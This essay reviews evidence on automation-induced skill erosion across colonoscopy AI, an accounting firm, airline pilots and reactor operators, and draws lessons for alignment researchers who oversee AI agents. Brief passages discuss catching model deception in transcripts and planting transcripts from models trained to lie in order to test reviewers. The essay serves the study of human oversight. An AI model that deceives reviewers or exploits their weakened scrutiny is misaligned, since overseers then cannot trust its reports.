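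| All | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |

Without Centre 3, the rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the confidence interval just includes no change. Dropping the centre with the largest fall biases the estimate toward a smaller effect, but it shows how much the result depends on that centre. Budzyń and colleagues mention that the high starting rates at Centres 1 and 3 may have been partly luck, in which case those rates would have fallen anyway. But then the rates at the centres that started low should also have risen, and they didn't.

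Figures for individual doctors are much less reliable. In The Hospitalist, Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University Hospital, says his own rate could vary by 8% or more by chance over so few procedures. He still calls the study "certainly a signal".

Detection of the most dangerous growths also didn't fall. The doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the adenomas the doctors stopped finding were mostly less advanced.

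### Lost skill, lost effort or different patients

The detection rate could fall because doctors have become worse at recognising growths or at handling the camera, even though they look as hard as before. It could also fall because they look less hard, perhaps without knowing it, though they could still find the growths. Or they could be as skilled and careful as ever but have different patients or less time.

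The patients changed after Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The median age dropped from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%. Men have more adenomas and younger patients have fewer, so the first change should have lowered the detection rate and the second should have raised it. The doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones, so every ten-point drop in the share of older patients would lower the overall rate by about two points. The adjustment sorted patients only into those under 60 and those 60 or over, so it could have missed age differences within each group. For more than a third of patients, the records did not give a reason for the colonoscopy.

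In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, and that tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths. This is plausible, but the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than those figures suggest, because the study counted only diagnostic procedures and many of the extra ones probably replaced screening procedures.

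Somebody may also have influenced which patients had AI. The automatic switch stopped doctors from choosing during a procedure, but whoever booked appointments could in principle have put certain patients on certain days. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, says it is unclear whether every patient in the later group without AI had been randomised into it. She also regrets the lack of data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor took to draw the tube back out. Shorter withdrawals would have pointed to haste or lower effort.

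On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3% (186 of 734), higher than on days without it but below the 28.4% from before the tool was introduced. An earlier trial of the same device found a relative gain of about 20%, which would have raised the original 28.4% to about 34%. Detection may therefore have dropped on both kinds of day. Different patients or crowded schedules would explain this. So would a habit of examining the lining less thoroughly, since the tool can't mark growths that never come into view. A lost ability to spot growths on the screen fits less well, because the tool does that for the doctor. This evidence is weak, since the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could be chance, and some studies of everyday practice have found no benefit from these tools.

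Lack of practice explains the result even less well. The doctors still did nearly half of their later procedures without AI, an average of 34 each compared with 42 in the earlier period. Such a small reduction over three months is unlikely to erode a skill built over 27 years. Osmani also doubts that skill could vanish so fast, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits.

Budzyń and colleagues use the word "deskilling" in their paper's title, but the mechanism they propose is closer to lost effort. They suspect that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors using AI moved their eyes less during colonoscopy, and a mammogram study in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Expecting help can't remove a skill in one sitting, so the mammogram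 result is evidence about effort. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Marcin Romańczyk, who helped lead the Polish study, said the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less without AI or examined patients differently. The team also did not check whether the decline reversed.

### The letters and the reply

In one of several letters the journal published about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the decline but argue that it is not a reason to retreat from AI. They describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise part of a task less once a tool reliably does it, and turn their attention to something else, such as exposing more of the lining or judging which growths matter. They think this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring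 performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular work with the AI off.

The Polish figures show no sign that any attention the doctors reallocated went somewhere useful. If they had turned to more important growths, they should have found more of them, but the detection rate for advanced adenomas stayed the same.

Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists in Israel, worry more about trainees, who may learn to watch for the AI's boxes instead of growths. They also point to sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and easy to miss. The Polish study left these lesions out of its detection rate, and the Polish researchers agree in their reply that the decline might be larger with them included.

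In that reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori say their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials must now establish whether the effect is real. They also repeat that if using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, randomised trials that compared the two kinds of day have overstated what AI adds. Zhou thinks nobody can support this claim without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the comparison group had been using AI. The same error could occur in alignment research if a company compared reviewers with and without an AI assistant a year after introducing it. Part of the gap might come from reviewers having become worse at working without the assistant.

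### Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a follow-up is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026). In this study, 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 mm or more.

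| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the tool. Their later rate was still a few points above their starting rate, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the patients they saw. The experienced doctors hardly changed at any point. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the tool left no lasting gain or loss of skill.

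They reconcile this with the Polish result by noting that when the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A decline that appears only while doctors are using AI, and passes once they stop, would explain both results and would look a lot like a loss of effort.

The experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the tool enough to lose any skill, since they got no benefit from it and, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest, some may have disliked it. The study's measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, where less careful looking would probably show first. A real decline is still possible, because the lower end of the confidence interval for the experienced doctors corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The third phase also lasted months, so the average could hide a slump in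 the first weeks after the doctors lost the tool.

The difference between the Polish study and a Japanese one is harder to explain by timing alone. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors kept working both with and without it, as they had in Poland. Detection rates without AI did not fall, and doctors who started with high rates kept improving. Pedersen and colleagues caution that people get better over three years anyway, which could hide a modest loss.

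Even an improved detection rate can be misleading. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, notes that doctors working without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. It suggests that the AI's boxes may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. The differences are too large to be due to chance, but the researchers matched patients statistically, and the two groups may still have differed in ways the matching missed.

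Budzyń and colleagues asked for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in a random order. Until someone runs one, the most likely explanation for the Polish decline is a mix of some reduced effort and some change in patients.

### What to do about each kind of loss

A doctor who has only been looking less carefully may return to her old detection rate as soon as she sees her figures or learns that the AI tool is permanently gone. If she has lost skill, she needs practice with feedback, and someone has to cover for her in the meantime. A hospital that mistook lost skill for reduced effort would send out a reminder, which wouldn't help. Testing the same doctors repeatedly without AI would help distinguish the two causes, since effort should recover within a few sessions and skill more slowly.

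A drop in effort harms patients while it lasts, because a missed adenoma is just as dangerous when the doctor could have found it. Effort also doesn't return by itself if nobody notices the drop.

The Polish centres already had the AI off for about half of their procedures, and detection fell on those procedures. If AI caused the decline, then unaided work alone did not prevent it, which is a problem for the letter writers' advice to schedule work with the AI off and for Bainbridge's similar advice to plant operators. Unaided work might do better if doctors saw their own results, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian researchers tested that.

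Some doctors doubt that the decline matters. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says that new technology has made plenty of old skills obsolete without doing harm. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, answers that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision, since a system's performance may get worse as the world changes after its training. His argument applies more strongly to alignment research, whose purpose is to find out whether AI systems have gone wrong.

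### Reading transcripts without a summary

Unlike the surveys at AI companies, the Polish study measured the judgement of experienced people directly, and any decline took only about three months. The nearest equivalent in alignment research would test how often researchers spot signs of deception in transcripts of what a model said and did, without an AI summary.

Adenomas are easier to study than deception in transcripts because they are common and a laboratory can confirm them. The doctors found one in roughly every four patients, so a few hundred procedures were enough to reveal a change. If one transcript in a thousand contained deception, a researcher who read 648 of them would have about an even chance of seeing none. No laboratory test shows whether a model knew that what it said was false. To test researchers, a developer would have to plant transcripts from models it had trained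 to lie, and a researcher who is good at catching those might still miss deception that nobody designed.

An AI summary also takes over more of the work than the endoscopy tool did. The Polish doctors still handled the endoscope and saw the whole image, and the AI only added boxes to it. A researcher who reads a summary may not see the transcript at all. If boxes can change how a doctor with 27 years of experience looks at the bowel, a summary could change a researcher's reading habits more, though no one has tested this.

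The Polish researchers could look for a decline only because the centres had kept records from before they introduced the tool. Many alignment researchers already read transcripts with AI help, so it may be too late to record a baseline of their unaided skill. A developer could still record one for new staff before they start using AI, or for its current reviewers before it gives them the next tool.

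## An accounting firm that switched off its software

Researchers could compare the Polish doctors' work with and without AI because the centres switched the tool off on some days. Staff at an accounting firm in Finland relied on one program for years without a break, and they discovered what they could no longer do only after managers withdrew it.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, reconstructed what happened from interviews. The firm, which they give the pseudonym AccComp, had nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about €130 million. They studied a unit that keeps the books for other companies, including energy companies with complicated accounts. The researchers arrived in November 2016 to ask how accountants felt about automation in general, but changed their subject after three experienced accountants said they were struggling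 with a job that software used to do.

By September 2020 the researchers had held 25 interviews with 16 people. Thirteen worked at the firm: nine accountants, a team leader who did the same kind of accounting, the head of the unit and two other managers. The other three were the chief executive and the sales manager of the company that sold the software, and a director at the national association of accounting firms. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), drew on the first 18 interviews.

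### The job and the program

A fixed asset is something a company buys and uses for years, such as a machine or a building. The company spreads the cost over those years, which accountants call depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's books can differ from the depreciation on its tax return, and someone has to track the difference.

Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €10,000 a year in its books and deducts 25% of the remaining value each year on its tax return. In the first year it deducts €25,000 for tax and €10,000 in the books, a difference of €15,000. In the second year the figures are €18,750 and €10,000, which brings the total difference to €23,750. If nobody records the difference, it becomes hard to trace. Official guidance on filling in the forms is thin, so accountants learned the job by doing it.

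The firm's accountants did most of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program. (According to the 2018 paper, the firm used it for over a decade, but the later and more detailed account dates its use from 2008 to 2015.) An accountant entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method, and the program did the rest. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed. It produced a form identical to the tax office's own and answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask.

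The firm did take precautions. It made one accountant the "key user", who attended outside training and taught the others. Users could also press a key to see how the program had reached a figure.

In 2015 managers moved the firm to a central accounting system so that everyone would work on the same platform. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to doing those calculations in Excel.

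### A step nobody knew about

Before the change, the accountants told managers which features they wanted but could not list everything the old program did. One of them, whom the researchers call Amy, said staff hadn't known certain steps existed, let alone that somebody had to do them. One such step was recording the accumulated difference between books and tax. Another accountant recalled that the people planning the new system had left out what they considered a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the one that recorded this difference.

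For some months nothing seemed wrong. Then clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. The 2018 paper reports that nobody had recorded the differences for two years, which in the example above would leave the accounts off by €23,750 for a single machine. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to bring in consultants from the company that made the old program, who traced the missing entries and produced correct tax reports. An accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. By then the key user, unhappy with the decision to drop the program, had left.

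Sue, who had been with the firm for 15 years, had once known the job well but had forgotten much of it, which is an example of deskilling. Amy joined at about the time the program arrived and had never learned to do the job by hand, which is an example of failure to acquire skill.

The head of the unit, who was good at fixed-asset accounting herself, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the program's report. A researcher who defends a result by pointing to an agent's summary gives the same kind of answer.

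### How the accountants relearned the job

The accountants studied the law and the old program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and worked through difficult cases together. They could still open the old program to look at past records, so they copied its tax forms into Excel and worked out the method from the finished figures. Managers sent them to courses at the chamber of commerce, with attendance compulsory this time, and had them write manuals. One accountant, who had handled fixed assets as a sideline, now spent most of her time on them.

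By the middle of 2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. The firm later automated some of the repetitive steps again. It also told team leaders to stop handing out answers and to help only when the team was stuck.

This gives some support to the Anthropic engineer's view that fading skills could come back if people needed them. But these accountants could call on expert consultants and learn from seven years of correct answers. Alignment researchers relearning how to analyse an experiment could study their agents' old analyses, but they could not assume that those analyses were right.

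### How reliance feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a set of feedback loops, in which an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause. They argue that accountants can lighten the burden of their job by doing it attentively until it becomes easy, which is slow, or by giving it to software, which works at once but undermines the slower remedy. They adapt this idea from the management writer Peter Senge and illustrate it with coffee, which relieves tiredness today but makes it easier to put off sleeping properly.

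The accountants' own loop has five steps:

1. The program works, so they rely on it.
2. Nothing bad happens, so they become complacent, meaning that they assume all is well without checking.
3. Complacent accountants stop following what the program does, stop keeping up with the rules, and stop examining the reports before they send them.
4. Without those habits, their skill fades or never develops.
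5. Doing the job by hand becomes harder than it used to be, so they rely on the program even more.

The interviews help illustrate one turn of this loop. Suppose the tax rules for buildings change. The program's maker updates it, and the key user explains the change at a training session. Amy recalled tuning out at such sessions because the program already took care of the content. Some months later, the tax office asks about a client's return. Another accountant, Mary, described copying the program's suggested reply and sending it. The tax office is satisfied, so nobody has a reason to pay more attention at the next session. But the accountants now lack one more rule they would need to do the return themselves, and they depend on the program a little more than they did a year earlier. This could happen repeatedly, since the rules changed every year and the program was in use for seven years.

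The managers' decisions created a similar loop. The program freed the accountants for other work, so the unit got more done with the same staff. Managers saw these gains and no drawbacks, and they did not enforce training. Only the key user had to attend outside courses, and nobody tested the others. With less training, the accountants relied on the program more, which freed still more time. The team leader said that they hadn't recognised the danger because everything was fine while the program ran.

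The program's explanations may have made matters worse. The accountants rarely looked at them, but the researchers argue that knowing they were there reassured people and made them more willing to rely on the program. AI agents also leave logs and explain their choices, and a developer that counted these records as human oversight would need to know whether anyone reads them.

Being legally responsible for the reports they sent did not preserve the accountants' skills either. The 2018 paper notes that misreporting can lead to prison in extreme cases, but the accountants still sent the program's reports without examining them.

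### Why nothing showed while the program ran

A firm usually judges an accounting team by its speed, its errors and the complaints it receives. These measure the accountants and the software together. Suppose a team files 1,000 reports a year and the software gets one of them wrong on average. Reviewers who catch 90% of errors would let through about one bad report in ten years, while reviewers who catch 10% would let through about one a year, and none in roughly two years out of five. A manager could not reliably tell from one year's results which reviewers were skilled. If new software got 100 reports wrong, the skilled reviewers would let through about 10 and the unskilled ones about 90.

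Some of the firm's figures improved as skill declined. Questions from the tax office had been a routine part of the job, but after 2008 they almost stopped. This was progress for the clients, but it probably also removed one of the main ways the accountants had learned of their mistakes.

The accountants did not notice the loss either. Asked whether she had seen any danger at the time, Sue said there was none, because the program worked. The 2018 paper calls this latent deskilling and suggests it may explain why studies of business software disagree about whether the software erodes skill. This explanation is plausible but convenient, since it can account for any study that finds no loss. Testing people with the software switched off would settle the question.

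An alignment team could be in the same position. As its agents got better, more of their work would pass review, and the team's output could look excellent while its ability to assess that output was falling. The accountants had clients and a tax agency who eventually noticed that the numbers did not match, but an alignment team may have no such outsiders. This is one reason some researchers want to test directly whether people understand the AI-produced work they approve.

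### How much one firm can show

The evidence comes from a single firm and from people's memories. Only four of those interviewed had lost skill themselves, and they described changes that had begun up to eight years before the first interview. Nobody measured their skill before, during or after the program's use. In the early interviews, the researchers avoided the term "skill erosion" until the interviewees raised it. By the last round, they took the erosion for granted in their prepared questions, including one about why the firm had failed to maintain its skills.

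The accountants also had a motive to stress how hard the work had become, since they wanted the automation back. Part of the trouble came from managers replacing the old program without finding out what it did. A fully skilled team would also have struggled with the extra work, but it would have known that the difference between books and tax needs recording. Amy's admission that she had not known the step existed is the strongest evidence of a gap in skill, because a heavier workload cannot explain it.

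The loops are an interpretation that fits this case. The researchers showed them to four people, two at each of two other accounting companies, who found them convincing. That suggests the model makes sense to practitioners, but it doesn't test whether reliance causes the loss of skill or how quickly the loss happens.

The program also differed from current AI because it followed fixed rules. It was right year after year, so the accountants' trust in it was mostly justified. An AI agent makes more mistakes, and more varied ones, which could keep its users more alert or let more errors past inattentive users. The accounting task also had known right answers, which let consultants repair the damage, while much of alignment research has no known answers.

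One could reasonably argue that the firm's real mistake was withdrawing a program that worked. The researchers accept that losing a truly obsolete skill does no harm, and the team leader thought profit margins in accounting were too thin to do such work by hand. If the firm had kept the program, it could have continued buying the missing expertise from the program's maker. The nearest equivalent for an alignment team would be to ask the company that built the agent, or the agent itself, whether the agent's work is sound.

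### Simulated audits for trainees

Accounting firms now use AI for much more than calculating depreciation. KPMG used more than 100 AI agents to audit a large British company alongside its ordinary audit, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026). KPMG's head of audit in Britain said the agents had gone deeper than the human team in several places. A person had to step in when one agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. The British regulator says the auditor remains accountable whatever technology the firm uses. Deloitte (2026) says its agents draft documentation and preliminary conclusions for its staff to review.

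Junior staff used to learn by doing this kind of work, and Deloitte has changed how it trains them in England and Wales. Its head of audit there, Allee Bonnard, described the new programme in *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026), published by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. From September 2026, first-year graduates carry out simulated audits, both by hand and with AI. In one exercise they check a company's record of its cash against the bank's, and in another they review a cash reconciliation produced by an AI tool. They take 12 of their 14 professional exams in the first year and then work mainly on real audits. Deloitte's recruitment page, *Early Careers Opportunities in Audit & Assurance*, confirms that graduates now join a new training pathway but doesn't mention the simulations. The programme is too new to have results.

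KPMG's American firm trained nearly 1,000 interns differently in the summer of 2026, according to *ביקרנו במחנה שבו KPMG מלמדת רואי חשבון לחשוב בצורה ביקורתית* in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. In one exercise, the interns designed a logo while the rules kept changing. In another, they spent two hours using accounts, news articles and an organisation chart to work out whether an employee had stolen from a bakery. These exercises train judgement largely apart from routine accounting, whereas Deloitte has trainees do a task by hand and also review a machine's version of it. Nobody has compared the two methods, but the programmers who learned Trio by running into their own errors are a reason to expect more from Deloitte's.

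A simulation also gives trainees accurate feedback, because the person who built it knows the right answer. An alignment team could do the same by having a newcomer analyse an experiment with a known result. It could then give her an agent's analysis of a similar experiment, with a flaw in the analysis that the team already knows about. She would learn to catch the kinds of flaw her teachers already understand.

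Both firms' schemes are for people at the start of their careers. Sue knew the job well before the program arrived and lost the skill anyway, so early training would not have been enough for her. Aviation regulators, by contrast, require experienced pilots to keep practising.

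## Airline pilots and reactor operators

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots still handled the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps they had done, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations. People who have learned hand control thoroughly seem to need only occasional practice to keep it, while thinking skills seem to need frequent practice however well a person learned them.

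American rules follow the same pattern. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but has to stop flying by instruments, as in cloud, after six months of inactivity.

Airline pilots easily stay within these limits, since most of them fly every month. But on most flights computers now hold the course, height and speed, calculate the route, and warn the crew about faults, so a pilot can have a busy year and do very little of this work herself. The old limits don't detect that lack of practice. An AI company could make the same mistake if it counted the hours its researchers spent reviewing experiments but ignored how many of those hours they spent reading an agent's summary.

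### Sixteen pilots without their computers

Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and his colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, nearly three quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. They flew a descent, an approach to landing, and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away, at an airport most of them had never visited. A second 747 pilot sat beside them and carried out their requests, but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

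To test hand control, the researchers had the pilots fly with the autopilot, then by hand with a display showing which way to move the controls, then by hand without the display. Pilots missed a target if they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned height. During the descent, they missed 4 of 48 speed targets on autopilot, 11 of 48 by hand with the display, and 7 of 48 by hand without it. These differences could be due to chance. The approach also went well. The missed approach was harder, and the pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues judged hand control to be mostly intact, with some rustiness, although only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with all the aids off.

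Next, the pilots had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons on the ground. They had all trained extensively on this method, but none of them still practised it.

| Task without the flight management computer | Serious errors |
|---|---|
| Hold the assigned speed | 0 of 32 |
| Tune in a beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Reach the assigned height | 5 of 32 |
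| Stay above the lowest permitted height on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after breaking off the landing | 6 of 16 |
| Identify the point at which to break off the landing | 7 of 16 |

Only one pilot avoided all these errors. The others could still work the equipment, but they made mistakes because they did not keep checking the chart, working out where the aircraft was, and deciding what came next. Four pilots read out the height they had to descend to but did not descend to it.

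If research skills fade in the same way, a researcher who returns to hands-on work after two years of supervising agents might still be able to write code but have lost the habit of asking what each step of an experiment assumes. Writing code would not reveal that loss, so she could easily take her coding ability as a sign that her judgement is intact.

The researchers had no earlier scores for these 16 people and no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so they measured the pilots' skill but not how much they had lost. The loss is inferred from the training the pilots remembered and from the 1971 experiment, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues tested the same people twice.

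### Noticing a fault and tracing it

Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly switching off the system that normally warns of them. One made the pilot's altimeter lag behind the aircraft's true height, and another made the pilot's heading indicator point the wrong way. In both cases, other cockpit instruments showed the correct reading. The third, a blocked sensor, made every airspeed reading wrong.

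With one exception, every pilot said aloud that something was wrong each time an instrument failed, but their responses varied much more. With the faulty altimeter, 11 of the 16 checked another one, and 12 strayed from their assigned height, including all five who had not checked. With the faulty heading indicator, six followed it off course. When airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 triggered at least one stall warning, which means the wings were close to losing lift. Half of the pilots got no more than two warnings, and the other half got between 4 and 13.

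This part of the experiment is the closest to reviewing research. A reviewer may see an odd number in an agent's results, mention it, and approve the work anyway. A test of only whether she noticed something wrong would miss that failure, so it should also check whether she found the cause.

Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments during their airlines' regular training, but they did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for others. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

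Roughly every two minutes for the rest of the session, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, about the flight more generally, or about something unrelated. They were thinking about something unrelated 20% of the time when they used the autopilot and 7% when they flew by hand without any aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (correlation 0.76).

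Casner and colleagues think this is because pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow along while the computer works, and lose them if they don't. But nobody recorded these pilots' habits on real flights, and an easily distracted person might do badly in a simulator whatever her habits in the air. If Casner and colleagues are right, a researcher could protect her judgement by predicting an agent's results and checking its reasoning as it works. Like Bainbridge, however, they are not sure that people can keep this up.

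### Recent practice and long careers

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-cost airline a harder test of manual flying. They had to fly an approach in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, automatic throttle or display of control movements, and then break off the landing. An examiner rated their handling, and the simulator recorded how far they strayed and how they moved the controls.

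The pilots had between 500 and 17,900 hours of flying experience, but total hours did not predict how well they flew. The number of approaches they had flown by hand in the previous month, which ranged from none to ten, was a better predictor. Pilots who had flown more of these approaches held their speed more steadily, with a correlation of 0.44.

Ebbatson looked for links between experience and about 74 measures of performance, so chance alone would produce around four significant links. He found six links with long-term experience of flying by hand, not much more than chance would give, and 12 with recent practice, including the one for speed. All 12 pointed the same way. But pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, in which case the skill would explain the practice. Ebbatson and colleagues published this work in the journal Ergonomics in 2010.

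*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, in four groups of captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. The long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience, experience on the same type of aircraft, or time since flight school. Because the study compared whole fleets, pilots' choices about how much to fly are a less likely explanation for these results. However, pilots did not join their fleets at random, so other differences between the fleets could have contributed.

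Casner and colleagues seem to contradict these two studies because they found hand control mostly intact. But they counted only large errors, and a pilot can become noticeably less precise without straying by 300 feet. Their 16 pilots were also too few to show a modest effect of practice. Together, the three studies suggest that hand control gets rougher without recent practice but rarely fails outright in routine flying, while the thinking that goes with it fails more often.

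This is a reason not to treat an alignment researcher's seniority as proof of current skill. A researcher who ran experiments for ten years but has run none in the past year may be in the same position as a long-haul captain. Nobody has measured whether research skills fade at a similar rate.

### Advice that nobody counted

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded to an increase in handling errors with a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013), which encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand "when appropriate", both in training and on ordinary flights. The FAA set no minimum and said other measures might work just as well.

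Members of Congress then asked the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General to look into how pilots were keeping up their skills. For its 2016 report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, auditors visited nine airlines chosen at random from 81. They found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand and had not checked whether its advice had changed anything. Senior officials estimated that automation did the flying 90% of the time, but said nobody had analysed industry-wide data to confirm it.

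Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged flying by hand under normal conditions. One of these told its pilots to "fly the aircraft with the highest level of automation" and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. This resembles the FAA's advice, but the airline's managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

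Pilots' own accounts of how often they fly by hand are weak evidence of their skill. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs, all below the required standard of 4 on a five-point scale. Yet 80% of these pilots had said that they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, according to the Office of Inspector General. The assurances that Anthropic staff gave about their coding are weak evidence for the same reason.

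The FAA had reasons to leave the decision to airlines. Some high-altitude airspace requires the autopilot, and the number of automated arrival and departure routes was growing. Flying by hand with passengers aboard can also add risk. Pilots described the choice to Ebbatson as a "catch 22", because switching the automation off could increase their workload and let the aircraft stray, while leaving it on let their skills decay. A researcher who analyses an experiment without AI faces much less of this conflict, because she can work on a copy and compare her conclusions with the agent's, which takes only time.

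Aviation regulators issued requirements as well as advice. A 2013 rule gave airlines until 2019 to train and test pilots on hand-flown arrivals and departures. It also required training for stalls and for the loss of reliable airspeed readings, the fault that had troubled nearly all of Casner's pilots. But the FAA refused the auditors' request for metrics of how well pilots monitor the automation, and offered to define monitoring duties instead. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) returned to manual flying and monitoring, again with guidance and recommended practices.

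### The minimum for reactor operators

Nuclear reactor operators in the United States hold individual licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and they must keep working at the controls to use them. Section 55.53 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the minimum. An operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter (56 or 60 hours). For research and other non-power reactors, the minimum is four hours a quarter.

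Before an operator who falls short can return to the controls, the plant must certify that her qualifications are current and that she has completed at least 40 hours of shift work, under the direction of a licensed operator, in the position she will take up. The licence also covers only a named plant, so she must qualify again if she moves to another.

A second section, 55.59, deals with skill more directly. According to the eCFR, operators go through a continuing requalification programme, take an operating test every year, and use a simulator to practise abnormal events, such as a leak of the reactor's cooling water. Ordinary shifts could not provide this practice, because a well-run plant may go years without such a leak.

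Each part of these rules addresses a different problem. Regular shifts keep an operator familiar with the plant, and simulator sessions maintain skills that normal operation never uses. The 40 supervised hours help a returning operator who may be as skilled as ever but doesn't know what changed while she was away.

### Counting hours and testing skill

| | Flying by hand, under the 2013 advice | Operating a power reactor, under the federal rules |
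|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | None | 56 or 60 hours a quarter |
| Who keeps track | Two of nine airlines analysed autopilot use | The plant, which must certify an operator's return |
| Falling short | No consequence | No work at the controls until after 40 supervised hours |
| Test | Checks in which pilots could often use automation | Annual operating test |

A binding minimum gives an organisation a number to check and a consequence for missing it. The FAA's alert was advice and had neither, so the FAA could not tell whether airlines had followed it or whether it worked, and an airline could discourage flying by hand without breaking a rule. The two cases don't prove that binding rules keep people more skilled, since nobody has compared pilots and reactor operators on the same measure.

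If automation flies 90% of the time, as the FAA estimates, a pilot who flies 623 hours a year, the average among Casner's pilots, might spend about 60 of them flying by hand. A reactor operator could spend all her required shifts watching a stable plant. Counting hours prevents long absences, but it shows little about what a person did with the time.

The reactor rule also allows longer absences than it seems to. Because it counts shifts by calendar quarter, an operator could work seven in the first week of January and seven in the last week of June, with none for more than five months in between. In the 1971 experiment, pilots' thinking skills deteriorated within four months. Continuing training would fill some of the gap between shifts for a reactor operator. A team writing its own rule could avoid the problem by counting practice over the previous 90 days.

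Tests also have weaknesses. One pilot who conducted official evaluations told the Office of Inspector General's auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during an evaluation, to reduce the chance of a mistake. A test that allows the tool measures the person and the tool together, as the Finnish accountants' output figures did. The auditors also cite a 2013 NASA study suggesting that pilots who handle an emergency well in scripted training may not do so when it comes as a surprise.

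A pass/fail check can also hide decline. All 66 of Ebbatson's pilots had just passed their annual licence check, but the examiner rated the handling of 22% of them as tolerable and notably weak. The check kept out unsafe pilots, but an airline that recorded only passes would not have seen its pilots' skills declining towards the minimum standard.

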